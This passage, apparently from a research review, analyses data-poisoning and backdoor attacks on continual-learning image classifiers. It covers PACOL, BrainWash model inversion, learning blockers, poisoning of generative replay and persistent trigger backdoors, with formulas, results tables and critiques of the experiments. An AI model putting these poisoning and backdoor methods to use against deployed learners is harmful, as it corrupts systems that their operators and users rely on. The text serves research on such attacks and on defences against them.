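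The last term does the harm. The attacker looks for slightly altered new images $x_{adv}$ that produce nearly the same term while keeping their correct labels:

$$\min_{\|x_{adv} - x_{new}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{dist}\left(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{adv}, y_{new}),\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{old}, y_{wrong})\right)$$

PACOL measures how far apart the two gradients are using either their squared straight-line distance or their negative cosine similarity, which compares only their directions.

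Poisoned data can make a learner forget an earlier task even when the labels are correct. For example, a classifier with weights $(2, 0)$ is trained with the logistic loss, and assigns positive scores to class A and negative scores to class B. An old image $(1, 0)$ of class A scores 2. If the attacker labels it B, its gradient is $(0.88, 0)$, so training lowers the first weight, on which the old task depends. A new image $(0, 1)$ of class B has the gradient $(0, 0.5)$, so training on it doesn't change the first weight. But if the attacker raises the new image's first coordinate by 0.1, the gradient becomes $(0.055, 0.55)$, and training lowers the first weight slightly even though the image still belongs to class B. About 16 such images lower that weight as much as one mislabelled old image.

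The gradients change during training, so images that match at the start may not match later. PACOL therefore alternates between improving the images with 40 steps of PGD and training a copy of the model on them. It repeats this 10 times against regularisation methods and 15 times against generative replay.

### What PACOL achieves

The table shows Liu and Ditzler's final accuracy figures for the first of five tasks when poisoned samples made up 5% of the training data in the last two. Rotated MNIST shows the same ten digits at a different angle in each task, and SVHN contains photos of house numbers. Synaptic intelligence (SI) is a regularisation method similar to EWC. The pixel budget was 25.5/255 against EWC and SI and 16/255 against generative replay.

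| Accuracy on task 1 (%) | Clean | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Rotated MNIST | 63.2 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 33.0 |
| SI, Rotated MNIST | 54.5 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 21.4 |
| Generative replay, Rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
| Generative replay, Split MNIST | 87.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |
| Generative replay, Split SVHN | 71.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |

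PACOL did real damage, but much less than wrong labels did, as we would expect from the two-weight example. But its images were harder to detect with most of the filters that Liu and Ditzler tried. On Split-CIFAR10, with 1% poisoned data, PACOL lowered accuracy on the first task only from 78.3% to 76.9%, and wrong labels at the same rate did no more damage.

The white-box version did the most damage on Rotated MNIST, but on Split MNIST and Split SVHN the black-box version did slightly more damage at this poisoning rate, and the confidence intervals overlap. Liu and Ditzler nevertheless conclude that the white-box version is the strongest. Reading the exact parameters seems to add little for an attacker who can train a surrogate on a sample of the old task, as in the grey-box and black-box versions.

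Two things make the size of the effect uncertain. Liu and Ditzler did not test whether random noise of the same strength would also cause some forgetting. Also, under generative replay on Rotated MNIST, accuracy on the last task rose from 94.5% without an attack to 97.0% under the white-box attack with only 1% poison. Slightly perturbing so few images should not make a learner better at a task, so the clean and attacked runs may have differed in some other way. If they did, the attack may not explain all of the fall in accuracy on the first task.

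Li and Ditzler's earlier results are similar. With 15% of the later data poisoned, EWC's accuracy on digits fell from 66.7% to 53.3%. At 20%, they report identical figures for EWC and online EWC, a variant that keeps one running set of importance weights, so one set is probably a copying error. On Rotated MNIST, 20% poison lowered EWC's accuracy by 6 points and SI's by 14. Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC lost less accuracy because it keeps separate importance weights for every task. The attack is also fast, taking about 1.8 seconds on a graphics card to produce a batch of 500 poisoned images.

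### Reconstructing the old tasks from the model

Both of these attacks need images from the task the attacker wants the learner to forget. BrainWash, by Abbasi and colleagues, instead extracts substitute images from the victim's parameters, a technique called model inversion.

Inversion runs the classifier backwards. The attacker picks labels $\hat{y}_i$ from an old task and searches for images $\hat{x}_i$ that the model confidently assigns to them. Many meaningless patterns would satisfy a network, so the attacker adds terms that favour realistic images:

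$$\min_{\hat{x}} \sum_i \left[L(\theta, \hat{x}_i, \hat{y}_i) + \alpha_1 \mathrm{TV}(\hat{x}_i) + \alpha_2 \|\hat{x}_i\|_2\right] + \alpha_3 \sum_l \left(\|\mu_l - m_l\|_2^2 + \|\sigma_l^2 - v_l\|_2^2\right)$$

The total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle. The norm keeps the pixel values small. The last sum uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs and stores a running mean $m_l$ and variance $v_l$ of them during training. The attacker compares these with the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ that the reconstructed images produce. The stored statistics are a small record of the old data that any attacker with the full model can read.

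The main experiments use task-incremental learners with a separate output layer, or head, for each task. The attacker can learn how many classes an old task had by counting the outputs of its head.

Abbasi and colleagues tested how much the quality of the substitutes matters, using EWC on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. They report forgetting, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed:

| Old data available to the attacker | Forgetting (points) |
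|---|---|
| No attack | 5.2 |
| Inverted images, without the extra terms | 23.6 |
| Inverted images, with the extra terms | 28.8 |
| Real images | 28.2 |

The attack worked as well with reconstructed images as with real ones. Even the crude version, which requires only that the model recognise the images, produced most of the effect. Together with PACOL's black-box results, this suggests that an attacker needs either the model's parameters or some old data, and gains little from having both.

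### Optimising the poison through a simulated update

The second step of BrainWash finds the perturbations. It is a two-level problem, because the attacker chooses the data and the victim's training then chooses the parameters. Let $\hat{D}_{old}$ be the reconstructed images, $D_T$ the new task's data, and $\delta$ the perturbations. The "reckless" attacker, who ignores accuracy on the new task, solves

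$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon} L(\tilde\theta(\delta), \hat{D}_{old}) \quad \text{where} \quad \tilde\theta(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, D_T + \delta)$$

The "cautious" attacker also wants the victim to do well on clean data from the new task, so it subtracts that loss, with a weight $\gamma$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon} L(\tilde\theta(\delta), \hat{D}_{old}) - \gamma\, L(\tilde\theta(\delta), D_T)$$

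Solving either problem exactly would mean differentiating through the victim's whole training run. Abbasi and colleagues instead simulate a single gradient step, starting each time from the victim's current parameters and a freshly randomised head for the new task. If the step has size $\eta$, the old loss after it is approximately

$$L(\theta, \hat{D}_{old}) - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \hat{D}_{old}) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, D_T + \delta)$$

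The attacker can raise this only by making the new task's gradient oppose the old tasks' gradient, so that each step that improves performance on the new task worsens it on the old ones. PACOL does nearly the same. In the two-weight example, mislabelling the old image exactly reverses the direction of its gradient.

The simulated step also leaves out the victim's defence against forgetting, which this attacker does not know. In the one-parameter example, the attacker would expect the parameter to reach $a$, but it stops at $a/(1+\lambda)$. The attacker would overestimate the damage but should still push $a$ further from 0. With many parameters, the mistake could matter more, since the attacker might use the budget on parameters that the penalty barely allows to move.

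Abbasi and colleagues tested BrainWash on five regularisation methods, training a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of three datasets. They poisoned all of the last task. The table gives backward transfer on CIFAR-100, where the attack follows nine clean tasks. The noise columns give the results for uniform random noise added within the same budget.

| BWT (points) | Clean | Noise, ε = 0.1 | Reckless, ε = 0.1 | Noise, ε = 0.3 | Cautious, ε = 0.3 | Reckless, ε = 0.3 |
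|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 | −5.1 | −12.6 | −12.2 | −24.7 | −29.1 |
| AFEC | −2.9 | −3.6 | −8.8 | −14.4 | −24.2 | −24.6 |
| ANCL | −0.1 | −0.2 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −6.2 | −30.4 |
| MAS | −1.8 | −1.8 | −6.4 | −9.6 | −22.8 | −17.9 |
| RWALK | −6.0 | −5.1 | −14.5 | −25.5 | −32.5 | −21.6 |

Every learner forgot more under attack than on clean data. For EWC with the larger budget, accuracy on the nine earlier tasks fell by an average of 29.1 points from when the learner first learned them, compared with 5.2 points without the attack.

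The attack caused somewhat less forgetting when it came later. When Abbasi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into 20 smaller tasks and poisoned only one, forgetting was 17.5 points if they poisoned the tenth task and 14.0 if they poisoned the twentieth. Without an attack, it was about 2 points or less. They attribute the later attack's smaller effect to the poison making up a smaller share of all the data the learner had seen.

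### How much of the forgetting is due to the attack's design?

A budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 30% of its range. That is almost ten times the 8/255 usually used in evasion tests on CIFAR images, and a budget of 0.1 is still more than three times as large. At 0.3, random noise alone lowered EWC's backward transfer to −12.2, which accounts for 7 of the 24 points that the reckless attack added. For RWALK on CIFAR-100, random noise caused more forgetting than the reckless attack. The results at 0.1 show smaller effects but are better evidence for BrainWash, because noise left EWC's forgetting unchanged while the attack more than doubled it.

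Abbasi and colleagues also compared BrainWash with existing poisoning methods designed for ordinary training. MetaPoison, which also simulates the victim's training steps, brought EWC's backward transfer on CIFAR-100 to −22.9. Unlearnable Examples, which makes data useless for training, brought it to −21.4. Neither method takes the old tasks into account, yet each caused about 70% of the additional forgetting that BrainWash did. Much of the damage may therefore come from training on bad data, and the rest from BrainWash's targeting of old tasks. The methods differed more in their effect on the new task, where the victim reached 3.7% accuracy with Unlearnable Examples, 25.5% with BrainWash and 35.3% with MetaPoison.

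An operator who knew the learner's usual accuracy on new tasks would probably investigate after the cautious attack with the larger budget, which lowered EWC's accuracy on the last CIFAR-100 task from 68.3% on clean data to 42.2%. With a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 58.8%, but the attack also caused less forgetting, with backward transfer of only −9.5. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset, the cautious attack at 0.3 left EWC with 11.6% accuracy on the new task, lower than under the reckless attack.

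The cautious attack also caused more forgetting than the reckless one in six of the 15 combinations of method and dataset at 0.3, including MAS and RWALK in the table. This should not happen if the attacker solves both problems well, because the reckless attacker can choose the same perturbations as the cautious one and has no second goal. Either the one-step simulation finds poor solutions or the results vary a lot between runs. Abbasi and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

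Later papers, including those by Sharshar and colleagues and by Kluss and Bunzel, mostly study other attacks. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of BrainWash or PACOL at 8/255 with repeated runs and a comparison with noise.

### Damaging one task and sparing the rest

BrainWash damages performance on all earlier tasks at once. Han and colleagues instead wanted the learner to forget one chosen task and keep the others, so that users would have less reason to distrust the model. They train a small network to generate a perturbation for each image from the new task. The training objective favors a high loss on the target task after a simulated update and penalizes any change in the model's outputs on the other old tasks.

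On permuted MNIST, with a budget of 0.2, the attack cut an EWC learner's accuracy on the first of five tasks from 90% to 60%, while random noise cut it to 87%. Accuracy on the other four tasks changed by about 2 points at most. Without the term that protects those tasks, their average backward transfer would have been −7.2 points instead of −2.0. The attack was less selective against SI, where targeting the second task also lowered accuracy on the first, third and fourth by about 5 points each.

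On Split MNIST, the attack also harmed tasks it did not target. When Han and colleagues targeted the first task of an SI learner, accuracy on that task fell by 9 points, but accuracy on the fourth fell by 13. They explain that digits in different tasks share many strokes, so an attack on one task inevitably disturbs others. Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels differently for each task, which may make it unusually easy to attack a single task. Even without an attack, the learners forgot much of Split MNIST, which left less accuracy for the attack to remove.

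The results show that an attacker with the data of all tasks can cause such precise damage on a simple benchmark, but not that an attacker with BrainWash's more limited access could.

### A stiffer penalty as a defence

In the one-parameter example, raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 14 cancelled the attack but also removed most of what the learner would have gained from the new task. Abbasi and colleagues tested the same defence on real networks. They trained EWC learners on nine CIFAR-100 tasks with different values of $\lambda$ and then poisoned the tenth task, without adapting the attack to each value.

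The attack increased forgetting at every value, including 500,000, the best one for the learner in this experiment. Higher values weakened the attack only slightly and substantially reduced the learner's overall performance. The trade-off is therefore worse for a network than for the one-parameter learner, which at least gained full protection.

This could be because the example assumes that the penalty has the same shape as the old loss, whereas EWC's penalty is only a local approximation. The penalty may also leave part of the model unprotected. EWC restrains the parameters that gradient descent adjusts, but batch normalisation updates its running means and variances directly from the data. Poisoned or noisy images can shift these statistics, and so change the network's outputs on old tasks, however large $\lambda$ is. If this contributes to the forgetting, freezing the statistics after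 the first task should reduce it under both noise and attack. The experiment would be easy to run, and it might show that some of the apparent weakness of regularisation comes from the network's architecture.

Another drawback of a fixed $\lambda$ is that the learner resists clean and poisoned tasks equally. Hu and Duan study theoretically what a better choice of $\lambda$ could guarantee.

### Replay as protection and as a target

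BrainWash increases forgetting even in learners that use replay, which ought to help because they keep practising old tasks while they train on the poisoned one. The 2023 preprint tested only regularisation methods, but the version that Abbasi and colleagues published in 2024 adds two replay methods in the class-incremental setting, with a single output layer and 1,000 stored images from CIFAR-100. Under a reckless attack with a budget of 0.3, backward transfer fell from −18.9 to −23.1 for ordinary experience replay and from −9.8 to −16.6 for ER-ACE. When the attacker could read the memory, and so did not have to reconstruct the old images, it fell to −27.7 and −17.0 respectively.

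These effects are much smaller than those on most of the regularisation methods, and without a noise comparison it is unclear how much of them BrainWash caused. Uniform noise of this strength added 7 points of forgetting for EWC. When the attacker could not read the memory, BrainWash added 6.8 points for ER-ACE and 4.2 points for ordinary experience replay.

In generative replay, the generator learns from the poisoned data and can reproduce the poison during later tasks. In Liu and Ditzler's experiments on Rotated MNIST, mislabelled images at a rate of 1% cut the generative learner's accuracy on the first task from 93.3% to 49.6%. The same rate lowered EWC's accuracy by about 2 points and SI's by about 10.

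Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, designed an attack around this weakness. It makes the learner forget the poisoned task itself, but is designed to do so only after the next task begins. Giving a quarter of the images wrong labels, by contrast, would make the learner do badly on the task at once. In a test of this on Split MNIST, accuracy on current tasks dropped below 20% from the second task on.

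The attacker therefore computes a different faint pattern for each mislabelled image and adds it to that image. While the learner trains on the poisoned task, it associates the wrong labels with the patterns. It still classifies clean images correctly, so testing it on them at this point doesn't reveal the attack. A generator then learns to imitate the task's data. It tends to lose the patterns, because they vary too much from image to image, but it keeps the wrong labels. When the learner trains on the next task, it replays images that have the wrong labels without the patterns, and so learns to misclassify ordinary images of the earlier task.

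Kang and colleagues checked the middle step of this account with a detector for the patterns. When 90% of the training images carried a pattern, only 40% of the generated images did. A fixed white square in the corner appeared in the generated images nearly as often as in the training images, so an attacker who used one would create a backdoor instead of causing forgetting.

On Split MNIST, with 25% of the images mislabelled, accuracy on each current task stayed near 100% while accuracy on past tasks fell to around 25%. Past-task accuracy fell to about 30% with 15% of the images mislabelled, but stayed above 70% with 5%. On Split-CIFAR10, the attack removed all the benefit of replay, and accuracy on past tasks dropped to 0%. Filtering suspicious images out of the replayed data helped only a little on Split MNIST, where past-task accuracy still fell below 50%.

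The attacker in these experiments cannot read the victim's parameters and prepares the poison on a surrogate classifier and generator. In one test, the surrogate classifier also had a different architecture from the victim's. Mislabelling 5% of the images in that test cut accuracy on past tasks from 90% to 35%, a much larger drop than the same amount of poison caused with a closer surrogate. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so the gap between the two results probably reflects differences between the victims or between runs. The attack mainly requires the ability to change a substantial share of one task's images and labels, so a white-box adversary who can only perturb pixels could not carry it out.

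## Can an attacker stop a learner from acquiring later tasks?

Poisoned data can also make a learner do badly on tasks it has not learned yet. In *Catastrophic Learning*, a preprint from August 2026, Kluss and Bunzel call data with this effect "learning blockers". Their example is a system that learns to recognise new types of cancer as researchers discover them. An attacker could keep the system from learning the next type by manipulating the data for one update. The attacker might be a malicious employee, an intruder on the database server, or an outside company hired to train the model.

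### Six ways to poison a task

The victim task is the one the attacker wants the learner to learn badly. Two of the six attacks exchange data between this task and an earlier one, and need neither the model nor the learning method. In the label exchange, the attacker gives every image of the earlier task the victim's label. The learner might first see handwritten 2s labelled "9", then real 9s with the same label. In the image exchange, the attacker keeps the earlier task's labels but replaces all its images with the victim's. In the same example, the learner would see 9s labelled "2" before seeing them labelled "9".

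Only the image exchange contains a contradiction, because no classifier can give the same image two labels. But a classifier can label both 2s and 9s "9", so a network trained on all the data at once could still recognise every real 9 after the label exchange. A continual learner may fail because of its memory. iCaRL, for instance, assigns an image to the class whose stored examples have the nearest average features. Suppose a single feature is 0 for 2s, 7 for 7s and 10 for 9s. If half the examples stored under "9" are really 2s, their average is 5. A real 9 is then 5 away from the average for its own class and only 3 away from the average for the 7s, so iCaRL labels it "7". Kluss and Bunzel do not test this explanation.

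The other four attacks use projected gradient descent on a copy of the model, so the attacker also has to know the model and the learning method. Suppose the learner has just learned cats and will learn deer next. In a "coincident" attack, the attacker trains the copy on clean deer images and then perturbs those images using the label "cat". The learner trains on the altered deer images, which keep their correct label. In a "preceding" attack, the attacker perturbs the cat images using the label "deer" and leaves the deer images unchanged. The copy has to learn both tasks first, so this attacker needs the deer images before the learner trains on them.

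If $\theta'$ stands for the copy's parameters and $y'$ for the other task's label, each step is

$$x^{(n+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(n)} - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta', x^{(n)}, y')}{\left\|\nabla_x L(\theta', x^{(n)}, y')\right\|_2}\right)$$

The attacker takes 40 steps of size $\alpha = 0.3$ from each of 15 random starting points. The coincident and preceding attacks each have an attraction version and a repulsion version. In the attraction version, the attacker keeps the altered image with the lowest loss for $y'$, which should make the two classes hard to tell apart, while in the repulsion version the attacker keeps the one with the highest loss, which should push the classes apart.

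Kluss and Bunzel use the same step for attraction and repulsion, and its minus sign always moves the image towards $y'$. Choosing the image with the highest loss afterwards only selects the one that moved towards $y'$ least successfully. If their code follows their formulas, repulsion is a weak form of attraction. To push an image away from the label, the attacker would have to add the gradient term.

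### Why repulsion should block learning

Kluss and Bunzel argue that repulsion works because data far from an old class require large parameter changes, which the learner's protection against forgetting resists. The learner therefore does not learn the new task.

The one-parameter EWC learner from the previous section shows a gap in this argument. With $\lambda = 4$, moving the new data's optimum from 1 to 3 makes the learner stop at 0.6 instead of 0.2. That is 2.4 from the poisoned data's optimum, up from 0.8 without the attack, so the learner fits the new data less well, as Kluss and Bunzel predict. But 0.6 is closer to 1 than 0.2 is, so the attack lowers the learner's loss on clean data from the new task from 0.32 to 0.08. To block learning, the attacker has to push the data in a direction that moves the learner away from the clean optimum. An optimum of −3, for example, would take the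 learner to −0.6 and raise the clean loss to 1.28.

This example uses a penalty on parameters, but Kluss and Bunzel mostly attacked methods that protect old knowledge in other ways. They did not vary the strength of that protection, so their experiments cannot show whether it is what blocks learning.

### The experiments

Kluss and Bunzel tested the attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they split into ten tasks of one class each. They report 4,480 runs, although their figures for each attack add up to 4,500. Half of the runs are comparisons without an attack, and each result is an average over ten runs. On MNIST they tested only the two exchanges and only against iCaRL, but they used nearly every pair of earlier and later digits. On CIFAR-10 they tested all six attacks against three methods, and the victim was always the task immediately after the earlier one.

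The other two methods were ER-ACE and DER. ER-ACE, which comes from *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022), calculates separate losses for stored and new examples to reduce the bias towards the latest task. DER is harder to identify because two methods share that abbreviation. Kluss and Bunzel describe one that adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones. However, they ran their experiments with Avalanche, an open-source library for continual learning. *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles* (2023) used the same library, and there DER means dark experience replay, which replays stored examples together with the model's earlier outputs on them. The ambiguity makes the results harder to interpret, because DER often reacted differently from the other two methods.

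The table summarises how each attack changed accuracy on clean test images of the victim task on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Task that the attacker alters | Effect on the victim task |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Earlier | Lower for all three methods, by up to 40% for DER |
| Image exchange | Earlier | Partly lower for iCaRL and ER-ACE, about the same or higher for DER |
| Attraction, coincident | Victim | Near zero for all three |
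| Repulsion, coincident | Victim | Near zero for all three, with one exception |
| Attraction, preceding | Earlier | No change for DER, mixed for ER-ACE, more often higher than lower for iCaRL |
| Repulsion, preceding | Earlier | Lower in half the cases for DER, mostly unchanged for the others |

### Poisoning the victim task itself

Without an attack, DER classified more than 80% of the victim task's test images correctly. Of the four gradient attacks, the coincident ones did by far the most damage. But they poison the data the learner trains on, which can also make networks that aren't continual learners fail.

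*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, by Pawlak and colleagues, includes the comparison with joint training that Kluss and Bunzel's experiments lack. When they blurred all the training images of two CIFAR-10 classes and trained a network on all ten classes together, accuracy on clean images of those two classes fell from 93.6% to 0.1%. The network had probably learned to recognise the two classes by their blur, which the test images lacked. Perturbed images of deer could have the same effect, since the learner can associate the label "deer" with a pattern that ordinary deer images do not have.

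This explanation does not fit Kluss and Bunzel's report that their gradient attacks perturbed, on average, only 43% to 48% of the images in a task. That should have left the learner more than 2,500 clean images of the victim class, which ought to be enough to recognise many of the test images. Pawlak and colleagues found that blurring did little harm unless the attacker blurred nearly every image of a class. Gradient-based perturbations may be much more harmful than blur, or the learner may not have trained on the clean images as usual. Repeating the experiment with random noise on the same images would help to show which explanation is right.

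Kluss and Bunzel also describe the perturbations as hard for a person to see. The perturbation budget is 6 in the $L_2$ norm, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If these range from 0 to 1, the attacker can change each by $6/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.11$, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. The share of altered images is also far higher than the 1% to 5% in the PACOL experiments.

### Leaving the victim task clean

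An attack that leaves the victim's data untouched is a better test of whether poisoning one task can block the next. The preceding attacks, where the attacker has white-box access, sometimes helped and sometimes hurt learning of the victim task. With attraction, iCaRL learned the task better than usual in five of eight cases and worse in three. ER-ACE did slightly worse in five cases, but in another its accuracy rose by more than 20%. With repulsion, DER did worse in four of eight cases and much better in one. Four of eight is about what we would expect if the attack had no consistent effect. Kluss and Bunzel put the largest loss of plasticity under repulsion at about 10%.

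The preceding attacks mainly harmed the task the attacker altered, where accuracy fell by up to 70% under repulsion. Average forgetting was below zero for all three methods in that test, so accuracy on tasks rose on average after the learner had moved on. Kluss and Bunzel suggest that changing the representation in this way can reduce forgetting. It may also be easier for the learner to improve on a task it initially learned badly.

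The label exchange was more effective at causing this kind of damage. It requires control over a whole task's labels, but no access to the parameters or any other information about the model. On MNIST, it lowered iCaRL's accuracy on the victim digit for every pair of tasks, by as much as 62 percentage points.

However, that is a lot of control to assume. Both exchanges replace a whole task, and since each task contains one class, they remove every genuine example of that class. Anyone who looked at a few of the images would notice. Software might detect the change too, since Kluss and Bunzel had to get around Avalanche's automatic sorting and checks before they could run the label exchange. They leave versions that alter only a small part of a task to future work.

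The image exchange also raised measured forgetting on the altered task by up to about 25% on CIFAR-10, which Kluss and Bunzel count as damage to stability. But the learner never saw a real image of the altered class. If it did well on that class at first, it may have been favouring the newest label, an advantage it would lose when the next task arrived. The increase in forgetting is therefore weak evidence that the attack erased earlier knowledge.

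### When to poison

On MNIST, the image exchange worked best when the attacker altered the first task and targeted the last one, where accuracy fell by 60 points. It did less damage when the two tasks were close together. The label exchange showed no such pattern.

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) may offer a parallel, though it involved no attacker. Temporarily blurring the training images early in training lowered a network's final accuracy, even though it later trained on sharp images. Blurring them later had little or no effect. Temporarily permuting the labels hardly mattered at any stage, perhaps because the network could correct this by changing only its last layer. Pawlak and colleagues likewise found that corrupting the first task did the most harm to later learning.

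The MNIST result is less conclusive because the tasks always arrived in numerical order. The most successful attack combined the earliest possible task with the most distant victim, but these were always the digits 0 and 9. Kluss and Bunzel did not have time to test other orders, so the effect could come from the timing, the distance or the digits themselves.

### An attack without access to the model

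Kluss and Bunzel believed that nobody had studied attacks on plasticity before, but Pawlak and colleagues had published such an attack in July 2025. In the version that most harmed later tasks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attacker has only one task's data and no access to the model. The attacker blurs all the images in half of that task's classes and leaves their labels correct. The blur is a shortcut, because the learner can separate the blurred classes from the sharp ones without learning what the objects look like.

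For learning without forgetting, this attack reduced average final accuracy on the tasks after the poisoned one from 63.9% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.7% to 62.3% on CIFAR-100. These later tasks were clean, and joint training on the same data left accuracy on their classes unchanged, so the harm came from learning the tasks in sequence. The attack harmed earlier tasks more, and it changed EWC's accuracy on later tasks by less than one point.

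Pawlak and colleagues also varied the weight that learning without forgetting gives to preserving the old model's outputs. When they raised it from 1 to 10, the loss of accuracy on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 points, while the loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1. If protection against forgetting were what blocked later learning, strengthening it should have increased the loss on later tasks. They attribute the result to a less plastic learner also absorbing less of the poison. The attack differs from repulsion, so this does not refute Kluss and Bunzel's account, but it is the nearest thing to a test of it.

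When the learner kept a memory of 2,000 examples, later tasks lost almost no accuracy on either dataset. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this protection is somewhat artificial, because all the examples stored before the poisoned task were guaranteed to be clean. Still, memory may help explain why the preceding attacks did so little to iCaRL and ER-ACE, which both use one. The exchanges get around this protection by putting mislabeled examples into the memory.

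### Poor learning and lost plasticity

Low accuracy on a new task does not by itself show that a learner has lost plasticity. *AltNet* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines a network as having lost plasticity if training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. Under a coincident attack, a fresh network would probably learn the poisoned data just as badly. In that case, the data would be causing the low accuracy, and the learner might learn the same task normally from clean images. Neither Kluss and Bunzel nor Pawlak and colleagues report a comparison with a fresh network trained on the victim task.

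Networks can lose plasticity in the stricter sense even without an attacker. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) shows this loss on MNIST digits with random labels, a setup that resembles a label exchange that never stops. One suspected cause is that more and more neurons become inactive during training, which reduces the network's usable capacity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that most experiments switch tasks abruptly, and that the loss is less severe when the data change gradually.

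An attacker might try to cause this kind of damage directly, for example by choosing data that deactivate as many neurons as possible. The learner could then have trouble with every later task, including ones the attacker knows nothing about. White-box access would help, because the attacker could see which neurons still respond. No published attack seems to have tried this, and nobody appears to have independently tested Kluss and Bunzel's attacks.

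## Do backdoors survive later learning?

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only while the model keeps it. A fixed model keeps it indefinitely, but a continual learner keeps changing its parameters, so catastrophic forgetting could erase the backdoor. Methods that limit forgetting could also preserve it, since a penalty or a replayed example may protect a planted association as well as a genuine one. For backdoors, unlike the triggerless poisoning in the last two sections, researchers report a success rate, which is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label.

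### How later training affects a trigger

A linear classifier shows that a trigger can survive without any protection against forgetting. Suppose its weights are $(2, 0, 0)$, a positive score means class A, and the third input is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. An image $(1, 0, 0)$ of class A scores 2. The attacker adds triggered images labeled B, and training lowers the third weight to −5. With the trigger, the same image becomes $(1, 0, 1)$ and scores −3, so the classifier assigns it to class B. The clean image still scores 2.

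Training on clean data from later tasks does not change the third weight, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, and the third input is 0 in every clean image. The backdoor can still stop working if another weight changes. For example, if a later task raises the first weight from 2 to 6, the triggered image scores 1 and returns to class A. The trigger lowers the score by as much as before, but the object in the image now raises it by more than that.

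In a deep network, detecting triggers and detecting objects use many of the same parameters, so clean training can also disturb the network's response to the trigger. EWC resists such changes, but how well it protects a backdoor depends on which parameters the backdoor uses. EWC measures a parameter's importance by its squared gradient, averaged over the task's examples. If 1% of the images contain the trigger, and a parameter's squared gradient averages 0.2 on those images and 0 on all others, its importance is 0.002. A parameter with a squared gradient of 0.2 on every image has an importance of 0.2, so EWC penalizes changes to it a hundred times more strongly. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it relies on parameters that the clean task also needs.

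### Triggers planted after the target task

The earliest of these attacks is in Umer, Dawson and Polikar's *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020). They trained an EWC learner on five tasks, and the attacker wanted it to misclassify images from the first. The attacker put a small grey square in the corner of 1% of the training images in some or all of the later tasks and gave those images a wrong label, which for permuted MNIST was always "0". The attacker could not read the parameters or alter the first task's data. Umer et al. call the result a false memory because the learner gives wrong answers about a task it originally learned from clean data.

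After the attacker had poisoned all four later tasks of permuted MNIST, the learner still classified 98.0% of clean first-task images correctly. When half of the test images contained the square, accuracy fell to 68.6%, so the square changed the result for about 59% of the images that contained it. When the attacker poisoned only the last task, accuracy fell to 91.4%, so the square changed the result for only about 13% of those images. At that rate an attacker could not count on any particular image being misclassified, though Umer and colleagues describe even this weaker attack as a critical vulnerability. On Split MNIST, the square changed between 42% and 45% of the results regardless of how many tasks the attacker had poisoned.

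In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021), Umer and Polikar replaced the square with a faint frame around the digit. The frame raises black pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same change as the 8/255 common in evasion tests. They again poisoned 1% of every task after the first. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022), they poisoned only the last task. At test time, they put the frame on every first-task image except the 0s, since "0" was the attacker's target label.

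| Accuracy on task 1, Rotated MNIST (%) | No attack | All later tasks poisoned | Last task poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88 | 10 | 10 |
| Online EWC | 87 | 10 | 11 |
| SI | 88 | 11 | 14 |
| Generative replay | 96 | 12 | 11 |
| Generative replay with soft labels | 97 | 11 | 11 |

An accuracy of about 10% means the attack succeeded almost completely, because only the untouched 0s are still classified correctly. Accuracy on the other tasks stayed within about two percentage points of normal. The 2022 attack also worked on colour images. With generative replay, the frame made the model output the attacker's label 98% of the time on Split SVHN and 99% on Split-CIFAR10.

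The frame worked much better than the square even when the attacker poisoned only the last task. One likely reason is that a frame five pixels wide covers 460 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, and many small changes can add up to a large change in the score, as they do in the fast gradient sign method. Unlike permuted digits, rotated digits also resemble one another from task to task, so a trigger learned on one task should carry over more easily to another. The papers do not test the two explanations separately.

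Generative replay requires a more informed attacker. The learner keeps rehearsing clean images of the target task, which Umer and Polikar describe as a natural defence against an attacker who does not know about the replay. Their attacker knows about it, so it adds the frame and a wrong label to images from the target task and hides them in the data of later tasks. Umer and Polikar do not report how well the attack works without this adjustment, so the strength of the natural defence is unknown. The adjustment also makes the attack easier to notice, because a person who could not see the frame would still see a few 1s in the last task of Split MNIST, which should contain only 8s and 9s.

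These experiments show that a trigger learned on one task can work on images from another, even when the learner has protection against forgetting. They do not show that the trigger lasts, because in all three papers the last task is poisoned and the learner never trains on clean data afterwards. Umer and colleagues nevertheless write that the model will not forget the planted association, since EWC retains it like any other knowledge.

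### Ordinary triggers fade

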